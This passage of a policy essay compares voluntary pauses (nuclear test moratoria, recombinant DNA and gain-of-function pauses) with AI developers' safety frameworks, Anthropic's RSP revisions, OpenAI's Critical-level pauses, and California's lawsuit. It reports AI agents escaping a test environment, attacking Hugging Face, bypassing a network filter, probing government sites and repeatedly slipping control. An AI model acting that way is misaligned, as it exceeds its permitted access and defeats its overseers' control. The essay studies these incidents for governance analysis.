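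The Soviet Union tested in the first days of November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower declared the United States free of any obligation under its offer but continued the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests stopped, and from then on the three nuclear powers of the day, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, all refrained from testing.

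TIME reported in 1959 that the suspension of nuclear tests had delayed a smaller warhead for the next Minuteman missile. On the suspension's first anniversary, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York called for testing to resume. Confidence in the monitoring was also falling. American officials recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* that the experts had judged their system for detecting underground tests largely on evidence from one explosion. By December 1959, a technical adviser in Geneva had reported that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

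Eisenhower had extended the moratorium to the end of the year, and he let it lapse on 31 December. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he called the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any test in advance. That promise was the country's only remaining commitment. The governments had not agreed on a trigger for ending the restraint, each decided for itself whether to continue it, and the only penalty for resuming was the blame for going first. This arrangement was enough to keep all three countries from testing for another twenty months.

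France had never joined the testing moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, which let the Soviet Union argue that the West was still learning from tests. In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series of tests. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August, citing the French tests and the tension over Berlin, and tested on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later with an underground explosion.

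The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests before the end of the year, including the largest explosion ever made. Everyone could see the breach, but the preparations had been secret, and two days' notice gave the other side no time to catch up. Under such a moratorium, whoever prepares first gains an advantage by breaking it. A long compulsory notice period would have reduced that advantage if others could verify that no preparations had begun before the notice.

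### The American moratorium since 1992

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. Soon afterwards Congress imposed a nine-month halt. The law then allowed a few tests until September 1996 and banned them after that unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and never carried out the permitted tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the statutory ban, so for most of the moratorium no such law has prevented a president from resuming tests. The United States has signed but never ratified a treaty banning tests.

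The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted mainly because the country lost little by it. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 tests, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, so it began the moratorium with more data than any other country. Since 1994 it has also used supercomputer models and laboratory experiments to certify its weapons, according to *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Losey (2025), in *Experts* for Defense News, reports that experts expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would let them catch up.

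In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions. In March 2026 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided how to carry out the order, but did not rule out underground explosions. In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, testified that there was no technical need for them, but added that the president might have "other reasons".

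DiNanno accused Russia and China of conducting secret underground nuclear tests. Both countries deny this, and some experts doubt it. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the allegations against China. A decoupled explosion takes place in a large cavity that weakens the shock reaching the surrounding rock, so the explosion is harder to distinguish from an earthquake or a mine blast.

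The moratorium therefore still held at the start of October 2026, but by then only the president's choice kept it in place. The technical case for it was as strong as ever. The pressure on it came from a suspicion of cheating that nobody had been able to prove or disprove in public.

### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have usually paused before anyone knew how great the danger was. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating bacteria that could spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put off one such experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to defer two classes of experiment until they had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

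The letter had no legal force. Scientists held one another to it through disapproval, backed by the possibility that funders would side with the colleagues who disapproved. To provide a way to end the restraint, the letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international conference.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could proceed under precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and that a few experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Companies did not have to follow them, though many did. As years passed without an accident, the NIH relaxed the rules.

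The pause succeeded partly because it was short and everyone expected to return to work. The experts who judged the hazard also wanted to do the research. Critics have complained ever since that these experts considered only laboratory safety, and not biological weapons or the ethics of altering living things. Their optimism about safety turned out to be largely right, which has helped the procedure's reputation.

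The next major pause came from influenza research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* in January 2012 that they would suspend such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it.

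The researchers kept extending their 60-day pause, which lasted about a year, because the rules they were waiting for did not yet exist. In January 2013 they declared it over in countries that had settled their conditions for the work. American-funded laboratories were to wait for new federal criteria, which came the next month. The same group had announced the pause, set its length and ended it, though they kept to it for much longer than they had promised.

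In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, the American government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers with existing funding from any source to pause voluntarily. A funding agency could exempt work it judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. *The New York Times* reported in December 2017 that the pause had originally halted 21 projects and the NIH had later exempted 10.

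Officials may have exempted almost half the projects because they had made the pause too broad at first, since some of the MERS work aimed to find an animal in which to test treatments. Or an agency that funds research may be reluctant to stop it. The pause ended that same month, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals before funding them.

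An executive order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. President Trump gave his science office 120 days to replace the existing oversight policy and threatened violators with up to five years without federal grants. The deadline passed in early September 2025 with no new policy. Meanwhile, researchers and officials had to use the order's broad definition to decide which projects counted as dangerous.

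### What the longer-lasting limits have in common

Eight of these limits are similar enough to compare.

| Limit | How long it held | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders see a breach? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American deficit targets | Under two years before Congress loosened them | High | Yes, but accounting tricks blurred it | Spending caps in 1990 |
| EU deficit rule | Until its first serious test, in 2003 | High in a downturn | Yes | A looser rule in 2005 |
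| German debt brake | Nine years at full federal strength, with emergency suspensions | Low at first, then rising | Yes | A partial exemption |
| 1958–1961 test moratorium | 34 months | High | Mostly, though not preparations | Renewed testing |
| American test moratorium | 34 years so far | Low | Large tests yes, small ones doubtful | Still in place |
| 1974 DNA pause | Seven months | Low | Often, on publication | Graded safety rules |
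| H5N1 pause | One year | Moderate | Often, on publication | New funding criteria |
| 2014 gain-of-function pause | 38 months | Moderate | Through grant records | Case-by-case review |

How long these limits lasted depended largely on how hard they were to keep. The American moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted longest and has required the least sacrifice. Germany adopted its debt brake before a decade of very low interest rates and growing tax revenue, then loosened it once defence and infrastructure needs became pressing. A developer's promise to stop would follow the same course, because models powerful enough to be dangerous are also the most valuable.

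A government can sometimes make a halt less burdensome by providing a substitute for the halted work. In the United States, computer models and laboratory experiments let weapons scientists do much of what they had used nuclear tests for, and weakened bacteria gave biologists a similar alternative in the 1970s. Without a substitute, people whose work has stopped still have a strong reason to push for resuming it.

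A visible breach does not always bring a response. The EU published France's and Germany's deficits, and its finance ministers still declined to act. Visibility helps when those who see the breach gain by responding, as the United States did when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Poor visibility can do harm even if nobody cheats, because a country that suspects a rival of secret tests may feel entitled to resume its own.

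A dominant funder makes enforcement much simpler. American biologists who ignored the 2014 pause risked losing the grants that paid for their laboratories, and the officials who controlled that money did not have to prove anything in court. But private companies and foreign laboratories with other backers could continue, as France did during the nuclear test moratorium. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no single agency could enforce a pause on them by withholding funds.

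Having a replacement rule ready preserves some protection after a pause ends, but it does not make the pause last longer and may even shorten it, as it did after Asilomar. The researchers who paused H5N1 work had no such rule ready and could wait a year for one, but an AI company losing customers every week might not be able to. Oversight can also weaken during the change from one rule to another. When the EU switched to new budget rules in 2024, its advisory board found that the Commission had paid less attention to surveillance during the transition, as Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reported.

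Eight cases are too few to separate these influences. The pauses in biology required little sacrifice, had a dominant funder and produced replacement rules, so nobody can tell which of the three mattered most. The 1958 moratorium also shows that a limit that requires a large sacrifice can hold for almost three years without a common funder, at least while each side fears being blamed for ending it.

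### When ending a pause counts as failure

It would be unfair to judge these limits only by how long they lasted. Berg and his colleagues wanted to resume work safely, so a pause that achieved this in seven months was better than one that took seven years. Even a limit that fails by its own standards may do some good. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings repeatedly missed its targets, but the cuts it threatened in 1990 helped produce the largest deficit agreement of its time, which was a success by Gramm's account of the threat's purpose.

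The argument is weaker for the test moratorium. The three powers released no fallout from new tests for 34 months, and their negotiations continued. In 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground. But the Soviet Union and the United States carried out more than 170 tests in 1962 alone, so the moratorium may only have postponed much of the testing. Nobody knows whether the 1963 treaty would have come sooner or later without the moratorium.

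It is fairer to judge a pause by whether the reason for it had gone when it ended. After Asilomar, biologists had safety methods that they had lacked a year earlier. The 2014 funding pause ended with a review procedure in place, though people still argue about how well it worked. In November 2003, by contrast, France and Germany still had excessive deficits when the ministers suspended the procedure, and in 1987 Congress loosened its targets because they were proving too hard to meet. Outsiders can apply this standard only if those who declare a pause write down at the start what would justify ending it. Berg and his colleagues did so in their letter. In December 1959 Eisenhower promised notice of any new test but gave no conditions for holding one.

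## The stopping rules AI developers write for themselves

Many leading AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

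### The if-then rule

The central rule in such a framework is that if a model can do X, the developer must delay training or releasing it until safeguard Y is in place. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one, so Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that if the company couldn't do this at once, it had to take temporary measures, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

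These frameworks usually focus more on the trigger than on the other three parts of a stopping device. The developer is the holder, because its own executives decide what the test results mean. The main restraint is the embarrassment of visibly breaking the rule, and the developer can escape even that by rewriting the policy.

The rule had an early test in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released the model slightly late. Infobae, which relays Bloomberg's account, reports that Amodei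 found even this delay painful. The episode shows that the policy could make the company delay a release by a few days to check a model, but not what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the fear.

Few developers have said exactly when they would stop. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold at which the company would pause development.

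### How Anthropic's promise changed

Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that the company would pause even if no other developer did.

The policy always contained an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate. Anthropic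 could have expected never to use the 2023 clause, but the later one covered a situation that is normal in a race, where some rival with weaker safeguards is nearly always ahead or close behind. Williams and Freund point out that the later clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed a more embarrassing exit when it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. A developer that went ahead because of its rivals would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

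Anthropic also dropped a promise about the policy itself. In 2023 it had undertaken to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next rules would be ready before they were needed. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But that policy did not include the detailed tests, also promised in 2023, to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds. The main list of revisions on Anthropic's website did not mention that the promise had been removed, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed the change.

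Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, went much further.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic can't keep acceptably low | An implied promise to pause | No such promise, but a public Risk Report must explain the decision to proceed |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals lag | Start from weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
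| Protecting models from theft by states | Expected at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Tiers set out two levels ahead | A roadmap of public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| AI that does AI research | A threshold at full automation of an entry-level researcher's job | A single, higher threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |

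Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. Whatever its rivals do, it promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards where the cost is similar. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and these cover models used only internally if it judges that they add significant risk. An outside reviewer checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Even so, Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet one of its remaining commitments.

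Raising the research threshold may prove the most important change, because models were approaching the old one. By Anthropic's own index, cited by the blog Tech Trenches, the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent later in the year. Whether such a model could replace an entry-level researcher is debatable, but the old policy would have required Anthropic to decide. If it decided that the model could, it would also have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

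### Karnofsky's case against a promise to pause

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay published on the day of the change, he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal. The policies were meant to make companies hurry to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to spread knowledge of the risks. His argument against an implied promise to pause has three main premises:

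1. Rigid rules about a fast-changing technology often turn out to demand the wrong thing.
2. If crossing a threshold would be very costly, a company will be under pressure to decide that it hasn't crossed it.
3. A company that pauses while its rivals continue does little to reduce the danger.

He concludes that the promise was distorting Anthropic's work without offering much protection in return.

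Karnofsky's best example for the first premise is Anthropic's effort to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thinks these were a reasonable bet, but worries that they took attention away from many smaller improvements that would have guarded against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled insiders.

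Yet Karnofsky also describes a rule that worked. The old policy required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) when users asked about chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something very like the policy, because success depended on many busy teams with other priorities. So the premise supports better-chosen rules more clearly than weaker ones. Karnofsky answers that most of the pressure came from a public goal backed by the leadership, and less from the threat of a pause. He admits that it is an open question whether the new roadmap will create as much pressure.

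The evidence for the second premise is unusually good because Karnofsky saw the problem from inside. He writes that he felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, although outsiders can't check that.

A company is under more pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold when admitting it would force a pause. Suppose the pause would cost the company 100, while denying a crossing would cost it 400 if the truth later came out. It does better to admit the crossing only if it thinks the chance of one is above 25 per cent. If admitting it required only a report costing 4, the company would do so at any chance above 1 per cent. Outsiders would hear of the danger much sooner, but the company could publish the report and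 carry on.

This is a serious defect in any strong penalty that a developer must impose on itself. In version 3.0, Anthropic addressed it by weakening the restraint, and still decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. It could instead have kept the restraint and let somebody else decide. Anthropic told critics that no well-established organisations existed to carry out broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that it could have helped to create them by promising to work with them.

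The third premise rests on what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone". Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone could not prove to governments or rivals that they should do the same. Karnofsky expects most would see the pause as a false alarm, and some competitors would welcome the chance to overtake the company. Meeting the old policy's next security level might also have required pausing for years, since he saw no plausible way to protect model weights from the best-equipped states in the time available.

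Williams and Freund agree that no single company can solve this problem, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have prompted governments to act. They expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead to cause less alarm. Nobody has tested this with a long pause. A company that can't solve the problem alone may still have reason to pause alone. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

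### What the revision did to trust

Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any change is bad. This is a sensible way to treat a plan, but it works less well for a promise, which is valuable to other people because it holds even when its maker would rather change it. If Anthropic will revise a commitment whenever it thinks revision is wise, outsiders are relying on the company's judgement, and the written commitment only describes what that judgement currently is.

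Karnofsky replies that the pause was never credible. He doesn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but the Risk Reports and the roadmap improved their opinion.

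They still have several complaints. Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was, and some now trust its new commitments less. Other companies may copy the retreat without publishing similar reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and normally decides what to remove from its reports before publication. It could also have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on the safety goals in its roadmap. Williams and Freund expect such promises to be a relatively small burden. Two of Karnofsky's objections also seem not to apply to a spending minimum, since it would be unlikely to put Anthropic far behind and would not require anyone to decide whether a model was dangerous.

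The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less willing to give the company credit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but writes that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. He also considers the standard that Anthropic wants rivals to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the mixed record, the text of version 3.0 gives readers little help in predicting when Anthropic will do the right thing.

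### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised that at Critical it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This was one of the clearest promises to stop that any developer had made, and the condition for halting was met in the summer of 2026.

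In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

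On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

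OpenAI began releasing a model two days after placing it at the level where it had promised to halt development. This did not necessarily break the promise, which lasted only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard, decided that it had met it and chose when to resume. The promise was therefore closer to pausing until OpenAI was satisfied than to the plain commitment to halt that people remember. The August pauses affected valuable work, but they were partial and ended within weeks.

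A wider pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. According to a Reuters summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

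In these months, OpenAI stopped more work because of misbehaviour that had already happened than because of a capability threshold. An incident has a date and often a victim, so executives find it harder to explain away than an ambiguous test score. But an incident comes only after something has gone wrong, and capability thresholds were supposed to act earlier. In August Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules in response to the Hugging Face attack. That is a reasonable response to a failure, but it also means the company was preparing to change its promise in the same weeks that it was being tested.

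### Six weeks and fourteen days

In its most prominent pause, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026. He wrote that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that he would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

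Anthropic used part of the delay to improve security. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Some of this would be worth doing even for a company with no interest in public safety, because the theft of its model weights would also hurt the company. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will give up time than that it will do so purely for other people's benefit.

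Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In the same essay, he recommended that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* treats the gap between the two figures as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

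The more useful the new model is, the more progress Anthropic loses during such a wait. If the model would make capabilities research 10 per cent faster, the company loses 1.4 days of progress at the old speed in a two-week wait, and six days in a 60-day wait. If the model would double the speed of research, a two-week wait loses 14 days. The rule therefore slows the company most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. Anthropic will also have the strongest reason to abandon the rule then, and it could do so without breaking its word, because he describes the wait as an experiment.

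Outsiders can verify little of this. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Another gap is that the 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Anthropic decides what separates that work from capabilities research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches found no mention of anyone who would check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the new model.

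The delay has some independent support. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it said it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Making false statements to investors in a prospectus is legally risky, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus can't show when pretraining would otherwise have begun or what standard will end the delay. The 14-day rule came later and has no such support. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to a company's internal systems and staff, could in principle check both.

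Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. This is a fair point about short-term revenue, but a delay in pretraining mostly affects products that do not exist yet, so it may reduce the company's revenue next year. The same blog reports a longer delay that had attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

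These delays complicate Karnofsky's February prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had halted important work while rivals continued. Anthropic's leaders chose to delay in November after the company had dropped its promise to pause, so his prediction about policies still stands. But the delays cast doubt on the broader belief that competition makes any pause by a single company impossible. Companies near the front can evidently tolerate pauses of several weeks. It remains unknown whether a pause would last for many months, or hold in a year when the company was behind.

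### When the law enforces a developer's own text

Until recently, a developer that broke its framework risked little more than criticism. California changed this with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

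SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. It does not require a promise to stop, and a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier to ignore a promise but not to withdraw one openly.

A company can also choose which of its promises come under the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Its more ambitious statements can remain in the Responsible Scaling Policy, where breaking them may not violate the framework that SB 53 requires. A $1 million fine is also very small for a company like Anthropic, which went public in November in an $81 billion share offering.

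California's first major case about runaway AI agents uses broader laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, Bonta's main claims are that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models, that it acted unfairly by building highly capable models without matching safeguards, and that its agents' break-ins amount to a public nuisance.

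Only the claim about misleading the public depends on what OpenAI had said. The complaint alleges that the company assured people it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts this, developers will risk liability in California for their safety statements, whether or not those statements appear in a framework. The other claims concern conduct, so OpenAI could face them even if it had promised nothing.

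A company that makes precise promises gives a prosecutor more to compare with its conduct than one that calls its plans non-binding goals. If courts punish broken statements severely and dangerous conduct lightly, lawyers will therefore advise developers to promise as little as possible. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish something, and so does the nuisance claim, because silence is no defence to it.

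Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says that even his subpoenas produced little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

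Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. A count based on customers misled could be vastly higher. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he describes and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could require secure test environments and proper monitoring. OpenAI can revise its Preparedness Framework by publishing a new version, but it would have to persuade a judge to release it from a court order.

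## Permissions that expire unless renewed

A law or permission with a sunset clause lapses unless somebody renews it, whereas a court order stays in force until a judge lifts it, and a safety framework until the developer rewrites it. Gersen (2007) found in *Temporary Legislation* that American lawmakers have used temporary statutes since colonial times.

If nobody acts, a sunset clause on a permission stops the activity, while one on a restriction lets it resume. The biologists who paused work on H5N1 flu for 60 days had set a restriction that would expire, so they had to keep extending it. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run will likewise end in January unless Amodei decides to prolong it. A regulator that licensed the same work for one year at a time would instead require whoever wanted to continue to seek renewal.

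### Why the default matters

Suppose three bodies have a say over a hazardous programme, and each favours a halt with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If a halt requires all three to agree, it happens with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If permission expires unless all three renew it, the programme continues with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent, and halts the other 65.7 per cent of the time. The second rule makes a halt about 24 times as likely, even though the bodies' views are the same.

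Real bodies seldom judge independently, since they read the same reports and hear from the same lobbyists. Suppose that all three share one view with probability c and otherwise decide separately, and that in either case each body has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a halt. The chance of a halt is then 0.3c + 0.027(1 − c) if halting requires all three to agree, and 0.3c + 0.657(1 − c) if continuing requires all three to agree.

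| Chance that the bodies share one view | Halt, if halting needs all three | Halt, if continuing needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 16.4% | 47.9% |
| 80% | 24.5% | 37.1% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

So the default matters most when the evidence is unclear enough for sensible people to disagree. After an obvious disaster, all three bodies would probably vote to stop under either rule. They can also agree because they share a mistake. If all three rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to be wrong together and protect the public little better than one body would.

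Each body may also hesitate to object once it knows that a single objection ends the programme. If this cut each body's probability of objecting from 0.3 to 0.1, and the three decided independently, the permission would still lapse 27.1 per cent of the time. That is ten times as often as a halt that required all three to object, each with the original probability of 0.3.

The more serious drawback is that in two-thirds of the lapses in the original example, only one of the three bodies wants a halt. Any one body can therefore refuse to renew the permission until it gets something unrelated in return. Letting two of the three bodies renew it would reduce this power and bring lapses down to 21.6 per cent.

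### Three laws that ended

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In 2004, after President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, 52 senators voted to attach one to a bill that would have shielded gun makers from lawsuits. But the Senate then rejected the bill, the House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired that September. Because the expiry date applied to a restriction, opponents could end it by blocking renewal, without winning a vote to repeal it.

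The independent counsel law of 1978 allowed judges to appoint outside prosecutors to investigate senior officials. Congress let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in June 1999. By then Republicans had resented the long Iran-Contra investigation, and Democrats had resented Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Starr himself advised against renewal. In this case the deadline did lead Congress to seriously reconsider the law, partly because both parties had been investigated under it. The law empowered prosecutors in order to restrain officials, so people who feared government misconduct more than prosecutorial overreach would see its end as the loss of a safeguard.

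Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, made it easier for the FBI to obtain business records with an order from a secret court. It expired in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal that spring, but never agreed on one after President Trump threatened a veto.

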